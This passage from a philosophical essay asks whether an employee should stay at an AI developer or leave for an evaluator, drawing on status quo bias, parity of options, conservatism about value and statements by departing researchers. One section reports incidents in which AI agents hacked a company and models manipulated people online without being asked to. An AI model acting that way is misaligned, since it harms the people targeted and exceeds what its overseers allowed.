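Jacob Coxon changed his answer to the join-today question within a year. He worked on pretraining, the first and most computationally demanding stage of building a model, at OpenAI. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish report that draws on his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. He resigned on 8 September, writing that neither company was acting responsibly.

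The result of the reversal test depends on which alternatives a person considers. Coxon left OpenAI for another developer. That choice could have been right even if he should not have worked for any developer, because the more cautious of two companies may still be doing something too dangerous to help with.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his shares would have begun to vest two months after he left. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November, so he left shortly before those shares would have become much easier to value and probably to sell. Someone who considered only their own losses would normally have waited. Coxon may have thought that two more months of pretraining work would do too much harm, or that people would be more likely to believe him if he owned no shares. He pointed out to Axios that he had nothing to gain by talking up Anthropic's valuation.

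One of the people who discussed Carlsmith's shares said that outsiders tend to trust a speaker with no financial interest, but colleagues may listen more to someone who will lose money along with them if the company takes her advice. Giving up one's shares may therefore help someone who is leaving to speak in public more than someone who is staying to argue inside.

Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks but are racing to get there first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He thinks they would need extraordinary confidence that no better course is available. He was optimistic that the American companies could agree on a slower pace, but less hopeful about avoiding a global race. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and concludes that the dispute was never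 about the facts. But even if Coxon and Anthropic agree about the technology's danger, whether rival companies would keep an agreement to slow down is also a question of fact, and much of the case for staying depends on it.

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) describes a move very like the one Joan is considering. He left Anthropic in late August, before Coxon resigned, to join METR, an independent organisation that tests the safety of AI companies' systems. He thinks competition makes every leading developer put too little effort into safety. He would like the companies to slow down together, but doubts that politicians will support this while nobody outside can see what the companies are doing. He also says that companies that agreed to restrain themselves could currently face antitrust claims.

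Benton's argument is mostly about what he can do at METR. He wants to show that independent checks are possible, so that companies have a stronger incentive to deal with the risks. A person could accept this and still think that Anthropic's safety team does good work, because the value of staying in a job depends as much on the alternative as on the job itself. Benton's statement is also a poor guide for someone with no comparable offer, since he might have stayed if his alternative had been a job at a bank.

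Shaya Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) gives the clearest account of a bias noticed only after leaving. He says that he had not fully appreciated his own motivated reasoning until he left Anthropic, even while he was questioning the company's effect on the world. He joined in October 2024 and came to lead a team that built infrastructure for its researchers. He resigned around the end of August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He then had hundreds of conversations with people at other developers, people in AI safety and journalists. He dated the letter 26 November and updated it on 1 December.

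Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, describes how employees' bias against OpenAI worked. Anthropic justifies building powerful AI partly by arguing that its competitors would build it less responsibly, so the better an employee thinks of those competitors, the weaker that justification becomes. People who joined to do good find it very uncomfortable to think that their work may be harmful, which gives them a motive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report on his letter, Zarkesh called the company's culture a "hive mind" while he still worked there. He now thinks he was too prejudiced against Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI.

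The join-today question would probably not have exposed this in June, because Zarkesh would have based his answer on the low opinion of competitors he held then. His letter suggests a more specific check. Joan could write down what she believes about her company's main rival, then ask someone who works at the rival which parts are untrue.

Leaving doesn't guarantee a clearer view, though. Zarkesh's conversations gave him information he had lacked, but they took place after he had resigned, when it was more comfortable to believe he had been right to go. The people he met outside also share opinions with one another. His letter is good evidence that his beliefs depended on where he worked, but weaker evidence that his later beliefs are correct.

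Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, also resigned in 2026. According to VKTR, he told colleagues in a letter that both he and the organisation had often struggled to act on their values. He mentions AI and biological weapons as parts of a larger set of crises. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he writes that he was about to enter a period of quiet. Someone who mainly wants to live differently may be right to leave even if his work was making AI safer, so his departure is weak evidence about whether the work was helping.

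### Staying while stating the danger

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, where he works on getting AI systems to have the aims their developers intend. Nolan reports that Hubinger agreed, in a reply to Coxon, that people at the company really believe AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, vouches for his sincerity and points out that Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost ten years, since long before there was money in them.

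Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees are, the more they worry. He said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. According to RMF24, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that nobody was prepared for the consequences of continued rapid progress, and called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention.

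Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction, which is above 10%, describes the total danger, but whether he should resign depends on how much the danger would change if he left. Suppose the chance of extinction is 12% if a safety researcher stays and 12.1% if he leaves. Although the danger is terrible either way, he ought to stay unless a moral rule forbids it or he could do even more good elsewhere. If the figures are reversed, he ought to leave. So two people can agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether to work on it.

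They can also both be right, because they may do different work. Coxon helped make new models more capable, while Hubinger studies how to make them safe. Unless Coxon's work had some large indirect benefit, it would be easier for him than for Hubinger to conclude that his job increased the danger. Joan does both kinds of work, so she can't simply copy either of them.

Employees who state the danger openly have not persuaded themselves that their work is harmless, but they could still be overestimating how much they help. A person who thinks she is building something terrible can feel better by deciding she is indispensable, and the worse she thinks the danger is, the more she may need to believe this. Joan could ask what her team has changed in the past year that it would not have changed without her.

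Employees who stay can also speak out. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI developers signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI, according to Nolan. If such letters influence companies and governments partly because the signatories work in the industry, that is a reason to stay that doesn't depend on their daily work. It applies only to people who would sign such a letter, and former employees can still speak publicly, as Coxon did.

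### The case for having people inside

Dario Amodei (2026) gives the company's version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says the risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, it matters a great deal who makes those choices.

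Amodei also thinks that a careful company can make its rivals more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Similarly, if Joan resigned because her company had shortened its safety tests, and told both the company and the evaluator why, her departure might do some good that a quiet resignation would not.

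Amodei admits a tension in his strategy, because a company that leads the field has more power to improve other companies' practices but also speeds up the field by staying ahead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* replies that Anthropic leads others into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices, and that the second doesn't justify the first if even the best company's practices are badly inadequate. It also cites Amodei's concession that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front.

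This objection is much stronger against building the most capable models than against safety work. If a company could set a good example from second place, it may not need Joan's help to stay first. But it would still need people to study its models, so Joan would still have a reason to do the safety part of her job. The case for having careful people inside an AI developer therefore doesn't justify every job there, and anyone who relies on it should check that it covers the work they actually do.

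Benton describes colleagues who see no good option, because less conscientious people may replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The first worry assumes that a replacement would be less careful. This is plausible for a safety team that hires people for their concern about safety, but less obvious for a pretraining job, where the company might choose the next person mainly for technical skill and may have chosen the departing employee the same way.

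### When the employer changes

A company may change after an employee joins, and she may never go back and ask whether her reasons for joining still hold.

Zarkesh describes Anthropic as unsure at first whether to do capability research at all, then aiming to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually regarding pushing forward as desirable. The company had also promised to pause development on its own under certain conditions, but it removed that promise in February 2026. Somebody who joined in 2025 because of the promise now works for a company that no longer makes it, even though nothing in her own life has marked the change.

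Small changes are especially easy to miss. Suppose that when Joan joined the developer, the forward value of the job was 5 points, more than the 3 points she lost by joining. Over the next three years, five changes at the company each make the job 2 points worse. The value is now 5 − 10 = −5, and she would lose only 4 points by leaving, so she should leave. But if she compares each change with her original verdict and forgets the others, she gets 5 − 2 = 3 every time and concludes that the job is still worthwhile. If she asks whether she would join today, she has to count all five changes together, and she may find that she has learned enough to change her mind but hasn't yet done so.

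An employee will find the reversal test easier to answer if she wrote down her reasons for joining at the time. Carlsmith can use his post for this, because he set out his view of the company in it before his first day. Someone without such a record could look for old messages explaining the decision to friends, since messages are harder to revise than memories.

Incidents in 2026 gave employees of several companies new evidence. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Benton says that Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet, and thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. Marks stresses that nobody had asked the models to break into real companies.

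These incidents make the work look more dangerous, but they aren't all reasons to resign. If they show that current safety methods are weak, people who can improve them may be more useful than before. Coxon thought the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement between American companies more feasible, which weakens the argument that each company has to keep racing. It could also help employees who want such an agreement persuade their managers. Joan has to decide which of these effects is largest in her own job.

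Some later changes were towards caution. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He said the company did this to meet a higher standard, not in response to an incident. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 people from its main capability teams to alignment and safety. After training each new model, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on its successor.

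It is hard to say how much difference this makes. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if the company stopped all such work for six weeks of the year, it would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it would have made in 92 at the old speed. The delay would make an employee worried about the pace less worried, but she could easily still be more worried than she was a year ago.

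Zarkesh gives Anthropic much credit for these decisions but still finds it hard to justify the company's overall effect on the world. Another former employee might judge differently. If Joan's company takes two cautious steps after the five bad ones, and each makes her job 3 points better, the forward value rises from −5 to 1. She should then stay, even if she drafted her resignation in September. (At 1 point she still wouldn't join today, because an outsider would lose 3 points by joining.) So an employee who hasn't yet left should ask the question again, whether they had decided to stay or to leave.

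A company can also make a job less worth keeping by becoming more careful. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. If Joan's company did the same, she could move to the evaluator and keep much of the access to unreleased models that she had expected to lose. With this better alternative, she might have less reason to stay, even though her present job had also improved. If the company moved 100 other people into safety, her safety work might matter less, unless the new arrivals needed someone experienced to guide them.

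Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to the Associated Press. An employee there who can't tell whether a change is lasting may soon learn more from that decision. Before the company decides, she could write down what she expects it to do and what she would conclude from each choice.

Joan should also judge her company's changes as she would judge a rival's. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated their models' behaviour. Zarkesh was impressed when OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text, which developers normally guard closely. If Joan sees her own company's delay as a sign of good character but calls a similar step by a rival a publicity stunt, she is probably making the mistake he describes. She can check by imagining that the companies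 had swapped announcements and seeing whether her opinion of each one stays the same.

### How far the statements can guide anyone else

People who resign and explain why are an unusual group. Zarkesh says few people leave Anthropic. Some who do leave give ordinary reasons. VKTR reports that two researchers said they wanted to "start something new". Coxon's thread had 169 million views within a week, by paddo's count, and a thread giving an ordinary reason for leaving would not have drawn so many. Employees who stay and say the danger is real are also unusual, since most of their colleagues say nothing in public.

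Suppose 1,000 people at a developer ask themselves whether they would join today. Perhaps 900 say yes and stay. Another 90 say no but stay anyway, some for good reasons and some out of habit. Ten resign, and three of them write about it. The public would see the same three essays if 500 had said no and stayed, so we can't infer from the essays how common status quo bias is or how often the question corrects it.

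Most of the statements also come from people who have already made their choice. People who gave up valuable shares have a motive to think the danger justified it, and people who kept theirs have a motive to think they are doing good where they are, much as Staw's cadets came to like a programme they could not leave. Benton argues that the public needs evaluations of AI companies and has joined an organisation that carries them out, while Amodei argues that the world is safer with the developer he runs. These interests are reasons to check their arguments, but the arguments may still be sound.

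Few of these people mention asking themselves whether they would join today. Coxon comes closest in an appeal to other researchers, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish. He asks them to imagine what the next few years will really feel like, and to consider whether they would want to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. Like the question of joining today, his appeal directs attention to the work ahead rather than the years already spent. But he doesn't ask what would happen if they left, and a researcher might dread starting that training run yet still think it would go worse without her.

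## Where the tests give no verdict

Joan can answer the reversal test and the join-today question honestly and still not know whether to stay. Sometimes this is because she would lose something by moving in either direction, or because she has only two options. But even if she would lose nothing by moving, the right answer could depend on something that neither test covers.

### Jobs that are neither better, worse nor equal

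Suppose Joan imagines having settled into each job and, after weeks of thought, finds neither better for her. The developer's job is more exciting, while the evaluator's would leave her calmer. She concludes that they are equally good. Then the evaluator raises its offer by $1,000 a year. If the jobs had been exactly equal, the extra money should make the evaluator's job better, but Joan still finds neither better.

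Joan judges that the evaluator's first offer (*E*) is neither better nor worse than the developer's job (*D*). She also judges that the evaluator's improved offer (*E*+) is better than *E* but not better than *D*. If *E* and *D* were equally good, anything better than *E* would also be better than *D*. So they can't be equally good. This is the *small-improvement argument*, which Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974. Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) uses a similar example about careers in law and philosophy.

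Several philosophers have concluded from it that we can't compare such options. Chang thinks we can, and that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being *on a par*. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. A long series of sculptors could run from Michelangelo down to a very bad sculptor, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. We can compare Mozart with the bad sculptor, because Mozart is clearly more creative. If one small improvement in a single respect can't make a comparison impossible, then we can also compare Mozart with every other sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

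Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". The argument resembles an old puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing a single grain never seems to turn the heap into something else, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. Chang replies in a later chapter that hard choices aren't like vague words. If a man has very little hair, we can stipulate whether he counts as bald and that settles the question, but if Joan stipulated that the developer's job was better, she would still wonder whether it was.

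Joan makes no mistake by keeping her current job, whether the two jobs are on a par, impossible to compare or without any definite ranking. The same would be true if she had started at the evaluator and stayed there. So a person can prefer whichever of two jobs she holds without reasoning badly, even though her preference looks just like status quo bias.

She may have a good reason to favour her present job. Suppose she works at the evaluator on the higher salary. She moves to the developer, which is on a par with that job, and later returns to the evaluator on the lower salary, which is also on a par with the developer. Each move was reasonable, but she has lost $1,000 a year. She would have avoided this loss by moving only to jobs at least as good as the one she held. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) credits the economist Michael Mandler with explaining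 some attachment to the status quo in this way.

Levitt's participants tossed a coin when they couldn't decide. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, thinks this is sensible for equal options but irrational for careers that are on a par. She says Joan could instead *commit* to one job by putting herself behind a feature of it, such as the evaluator's independence, and that this would give her a new reason to choose it. Or Joan could *drift* into whichever job is easiest, which Chang also regards as rational.

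Joan could be wrong that the jobs are on a par, though, since one might be better without her being able to tell. Chang answers this worry with a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. If you have tasted both and prefer the taste of neither, there is no hidden fact about which one tastes better to you.

That is a good answer to the personal question, since Joan is the authority on how much she enjoys her work. It is much less convincing for the moral question, because whether more people are likely to die if she stays doesn't depend on her tastes. If expected deaths are what matters, staying raises the number, lowers it or leaves it the same, and Joan probably just doesn't know which. Chang also accepts that people need to be more confident in such a judgement when the stakes are higher.

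Joan can ask whether learning any particular fact would settle the choice. If so, she should try to find out that fact. If not, and neither job is morally better, she has to decide which kind of life she wants.

### Things worth keeping

Even if the evaluator's job is better, Joan might say that her team is worth keeping for its own sake. This differs from wanting to redeem past work, because the team could be worth keeping even if building it had taken no effort.

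In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a principle of this kind, a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. For example, we have a reason to stop someone destroying the *Mona Lisa*, even if he would replace it with a slightly better painting. Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's book *Finding Oneself in the Other*, identifies three grounds for this bias. A thing can matter because of its relationship to certain people, or because it is the particular valuable thing it is. We should also accept some things as given, without treating everything as ours to reshape.

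Nebel uses this principle to argue that it is sometimes rational to prefer something because it is the status quo. Bostrom and Ord would not call such a rational preference status quo bias. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence could say that either change would damage valuable ways of life. Nebel calls this only a partial defence, because the reasons for the change may be stronger.

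He doesn't think something deserves to continue just because it exists. He imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost, so that drivers wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. Few people would see a reason to refuse. So Joan has to identify something valuable that would disappear if she left.

Her job is probably not valuable in this way. It consists of tasks, a salary and a desk, which people mostly want for what they lead to. Nebel takes a similar view of Coca-Cola, which provoked a furious reaction in 1985 when it replaced its recipe with one that had done much better in blind tastings. He doubts that the original drink was valuable for its own sake, though he accepts that some people might see it as part of their culture. Joan may also value her idea of herself as someone who makes dangerous models safer. Nebel allows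 that a person can have some reason to preserve her idea of herself, but says this reason may be very weak.

Joan's team is a better candidate, since the principle covers institutions and practices as well as objects. Suppose its six members have worked together for three years and always tell one another when an experiment has failed. The team may be worth preserving even if a new one would do slightly better research. But preserving it may not require Joan to stay. She has a reason to stay if the team would break up without her, but little would be lost by her leaving if the other five would carry on much as before.

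A company's safety culture, meaning shared habits such as delaying a release when a test fails, is a less clear case. People value these habits mainly because they prevent harm, so there is little reason to keep them if different habits would prevent more. Joan has a reason to protect the culture if nothing better would replace it, but that is an ordinary reason about consequences.

*Against Conservatism About Value* objects more basically, arguing that Cohen's principle turns a known irrational desire to keep things as they are into a theory. This desire is a good reason to distrust the feeling that something deserves to survive, because people also cling to mugs an experimenter gave them at random minutes earlier. But some things may still deserve to survive. A parent would have loved whichever child she had, but she isn't wrong to refuse a replacement for the one she has.

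Someone who accepts the principle still has to decide how much weight to give it. Cohen asks readers not to expect him to say how much, in a passage that Harry (2007) quotes in *The Truth in Conservatism*. Nebel thinks that preventing harm and injustice is usually more important than preserving valuable things, and warns that people may use the principle to rationalise a preference they already had.

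Joan should also apply the principle of preserving existing valuable things consistently. If the developer's models could kill large numbers of people, the principle covers those people, their friendships and their cities, and it gives her a much stronger reason to protect them than to protect a team of six. She would still have to find out whether staying or leaving would protect them better.

### Duties an outsider does not have

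Suppose Joan promised a junior colleague that she would supervise his project until March. When she imagines that she doesn't work at the company, she also imagines that she never made the promise. She could be right that she wouldn't join today and still have a duty to stay until March.

Joan's promise to her colleague binds her more firmly than a decision she made alone. As Chang explains, a person can undo a private commitment as soon as she no longer stands behind it, but someone else can reasonably expect her to keep a promise. Joan can't release herself from her promise, even though she could change her mind tomorrow about a private decision to give the job five years.

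Joan may also have duties because of what she has built. Suppose she wrote the program that shuts down a model if it tries to copy itself to another computer, and only she knows that the program sometimes fails. She has a special responsibility to deal with the fault, like a builder who knows that a balcony she put up is loose. A stranger deciding whether to join the company has no such responsibility.

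These duties are hard to score in points. If Joan treats breaking her promise as a loss of 1 point, she implies that any gain of 2 points elsewhere would justify breaking it. Some people accept this. Others think a promise is partly meant to stop people from making that calculation whenever something slightly better comes along.

However, these duties usually end. Joan's colleague can release her from the promise or accept another supervisor, and she can explain the fault in the program to someone who can repair it. Her duties will often affect when she leaves, but not whether she does. They also don't entitle her to endanger people outside the company. If every month of her capability work adds to the danger, she could ask to spend her remaining months only on supervision and repairs.

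What Joan owes the company depends on what she agreed to do. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen warns that managers can tell employees to do research they never signed up for and dismiss them if they refuse. If Joan promised to help make models safer, that promise doesn't commit her to helping with whatever the company does next.

An insider can also have duties that an outsider doesn't, and some of them favour leaving. Suppose Joan assured a government committee that her company would never skip its safety tests, and it then skipped them. She owes the committee a correction, and she may have to resign before she can give one.

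Joan can't use either test to work out how much these duties matter. She could list everyone who would have a fair complaint if she left on Friday and ask each of them what would put it right.

### Rules that hold whatever the consequences

Suppose some burglars ask a careful driver to drive their getaway car. If he refuses, they will hire a reckless driver, who might run somebody over. Fewer people might get hurt if the careful driver accepted, but many of us think he should still refuse. Joan may believe that helping to build dangerous models is wrong in the same way. If so, a forward value of +5 for her job doesn't settle whether she should stay. The world would go better if she stayed, but she would be doing something she must not do.

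Bostrom and Ord leave such rules aside, but they mention in a footnote that a comparison of consequences can include a moral rule by counting an outcome as worse if somebody broke the rule to bring it about.

In Nebel's example, two strangers are drowning, and you can save both only by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. If you consider only the number of deaths, you should take it. But Nebel thinks the outcome may be better if you leave it with her, because you would be acting rightly. Joan could similarly subtract points from the value of staying because the work is wrong. But she would first have to know that it was wrong and how many points to subtract, and neither test can help her with that.

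She may also find it hard to see how a rule against *doing* something could apply to staying. Her contract continues unless she resigns, so staying feels like doing nothing. Her small, everyday tasks, such as correcting code and going to meetings, don't feel like imposing a risk on 8 billion people either.

But suppose Joan really did nothing and stayed in bed from Monday onwards. The company would get no more work from her and would eventually dismiss her. To keep her job, she has to work more than 200 days a year. This is more obvious if she asks "Should I do tomorrow's work?" instead of "Should I stay?"

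This doesn't show that the work is wrong. Almost everything we do imposes some risk on other people, and a rule against all risk would forbid Joan from driving to the office. A sensible rule has to specify how large a risk is too large, whether it matters that the people in danger haven't agreed to it, and how directly someone must contribute to the risk for the rule to apply. It might cover Joan's capability work but not the canteen cook's work. Her safety research is harder to classify, because it may also make the models easier to sell. The evaluator's work is also harder to classify if a favourable report helps a developer release a dangerous model. If the rule covers only capability work, Joan could stay and obey it by giving up that 60% of her job.

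Critics will reply that the rule is just omission bias under another name. Joan can't answer them by imagining that she is outside the company, because she would still have the same moral intuition. She could instead check whether she applies the rule to other people. Some scientists study dangerous viruses to make vaccines, and a leak from their laboratory could kill many people. If she thinks this work is permissible, she needs to explain how hers is different.

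### The same mistake from inside and outside

Suppose staying at the developer is 6 points better for the world than moving to the evaluator if Joan's replacement would be careless, and 4 points worse if the replacement would be as careful as she is. Let *p* be the chance that the replacement would be careless. The forward value of her job is then 6*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 4, which is positive when *p* is above 0.4.

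Joan thinks *p* is 0.7, which makes the forward value +3. But suppose the company has plenty of careful applicants and the evidence supports only 0.2, which makes the forward value −2. Joan will use 0.7 whether she imagines being inside the company, outside it or settled in both jobs, so she will get the same wrong answer each time.

People who think hard about AI safety disagree about these matters. In a post more than two years old, Ellen argues that technical safety research at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind is likely to do more harm than good. Ellen's reasons are that methods for inspecting and steering models help companies turn them into products, that research on dangerous abilities can give other people ideas for building them, and that a company that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic researchers to improve its models.

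One commenter on the post thought that if someone concerned about safety turned down a job at one of these companies, a less skilled and less concerned person would take it. He concluded that even capability jobs are probably worth taking. He added that colleagues may take a worried engineer more seriously than a worried member of the safety team, whose job is to worry. An 80,000 Hours staff member also disagreed with Ellen, who would rather see less talented people take the jobs.

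If employees of an AI developer each asked whether they would join today, they would give different answers, and the question would not show who was right.

They also disagree about whose choices to consider. The person who recommends capability jobs looks at what happens if one applicant says no. Ellen thinks this is too narrow, and compares refusing these jobs to a protest, which works better when more people turn up. Suppose a company could replace one engineer within a month but couldn't replace fifty at once. Each of the fifty could truthfully say that leaving alone would make little difference, even if leaving together would make a great difference. Asking "Would you join today?" makes this easy to overlook, because the question is about one person.

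Joan can check some of this. In the example, she only has to know whether *p* is above 0.4. She could find out how long the company took to fill the post the last few times someone left her team, and whether the new person ever objected to anything. The size of the danger is harder to check, and she will need evidence from outside the company for that.

### Values that changed on the job

Suppose the evaluator turned Joan down two years ago. She was miserable for a month, then decided that testing models was dull and that she had always wanted to build them. Now the evaluator has offered her a job, and she would rather stay where she is. She may have learned something about herself or only been consoling herself.

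Nebel discusses a similar example from the philosopher Dale Dorsey. Erin spent years trying to become a great dancer, failed, and became a painter instead. To avoid frustration and regret, she changed her preferences and now prefers a painter's life. Dorsey denies that this preference makes a great painter's life better for her than a great dancer's. He argues that whether one thing is better for a person than another can't depend on which is more likely to happen.

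Nebel thinks this principle is too strong. It would rule out even ordinary transition costs, because the cost of switching to the metric system, for example, depends on which system a country uses now. He also considers whether he would be better off as a great basketball player than as a decent philosopher. He loves philosophy and has little athletic ambition, and he sees no reason to ignore this when judging which life would be better for him.

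Nebel doesn't trust every preference that people form to suit their situation, though. The economist Amartya Sen has described oppressed people who come to want no more than they have. Nebel replies that they have strong reasons not to want to be dominated, whatever they have come to prefer. He adds that a preference can be useful without being correct. A bad singer may be happier if she stops wanting to be an opera star, but that doesn't make an opera star's life any worse. Similarly, Joan may sleep better if she prefers her present job, but this isn't evidence that it is the better job.

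Ellen believes that long hours among people on similar pay make it harder to think clearly about safety. The example in the post is a researcher who offered to read an outline and never found time, which shows little more than that the researcher was busy. Even if employees keep thinking clearly, they may come to care about different things.

Joan should answer the join-today question using what she knows now, but that leaves open whether she should use her current values or the ones she had when she joined. She could give an honest, well-informed answer with either. When she joined, she cared most about preventing harm, and by that standard she might say no. After three years of exciting work, she also cares a great deal about being among the first to see what new models can do, and she might say yes.

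For the personal question, her present values should usually count for more, because she will live with the result. She can still ask whether she could have explained the change to the person she was when she joined. She probably could if she came to love building models because she turned out to be very good at it. She should be less confident of that if she lost interest in evaluation in the month after her rejection. She could spend a few days on a real evaluation project to see whether it bores her.

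The moral question doesn't depend on what Joan has come to like. Suppose she used to think that interesting work didn't justify giving a stranger a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, and she now thinks it does. The stranger is in as much danger as before. Joan would need an argument that her new view is right, and she won't find one by comparing her old values with her new ones.

### Wanting to leave

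Both tests are meant to detect an unjustified attachment to the present, so they can easily miss an unjustified wish to escape it. After a frightening incident, Joan may feel that she has to do something, and resigning is the most obvious option. She asks whether she would join today, finds the idea horrible and takes this as confirmation that she should resign.

Earlier, when Joan gave losses double weight, she kept whichever job she had. Suppose she gives gains double weight instead, because anything new excites her. The evaluator's job is still 10 points better in some ways and 7 points worse in others. Moving there scores 20 − 7 = 13. Once she has moved, going back to the developer scores 14 − 10 = 4. Both scores are positive, so she will leave whichever job she has.

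If Joan could predict her reactions perfectly, the join-today question would expose her attraction to new jobs. She would say yes, because the developer's job would be new and exciting to her as an outsider, and that answer would conflict with her wish to leave. But she is tired of the job and probably can't imagine being excited by it. Remembering the last few times she changed jobs or teams would be more useful. If each new post seemed wonderful for six months and unbearable after two years, she should expect the same at the evaluator.

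The reversal test has a similar gap. Suppose Joan spends 60% of her time on capability work and thinks that either 70% or 50% would be better. The test doesn't require her to explain why, because she hasn't rejected both changes. But her view implies that 60% is a low point, and for most quantities low points are as rare as local optima. It would be easy to also require an explanation from anyone who welcomes changes in both directions.

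The reversal test can miss a wish to avoid personal guilt. Suppose Joan thinks a catastrophe will be slightly more likely if she leaves, but she can't bear to have had a part in it. She would refuse to join today for the same reason, so her answers about leaving and joining agree. Unless a moral rule forbids the work, leaving would make other people bear a greater risk to spare her own feelings, which is no better than staying in a harmful job for the shares.

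She could imagine a pill that, on the day she retired, would make her forget she had ever worked at the developer. If having the pill would make her willing to stay, it was the prospect of living with the memory that troubled her. If she would still think it wrong to stay, she is relying on a moral rule, and she should consider how she would defend that rule to the people who will be in more danger once she leaves.
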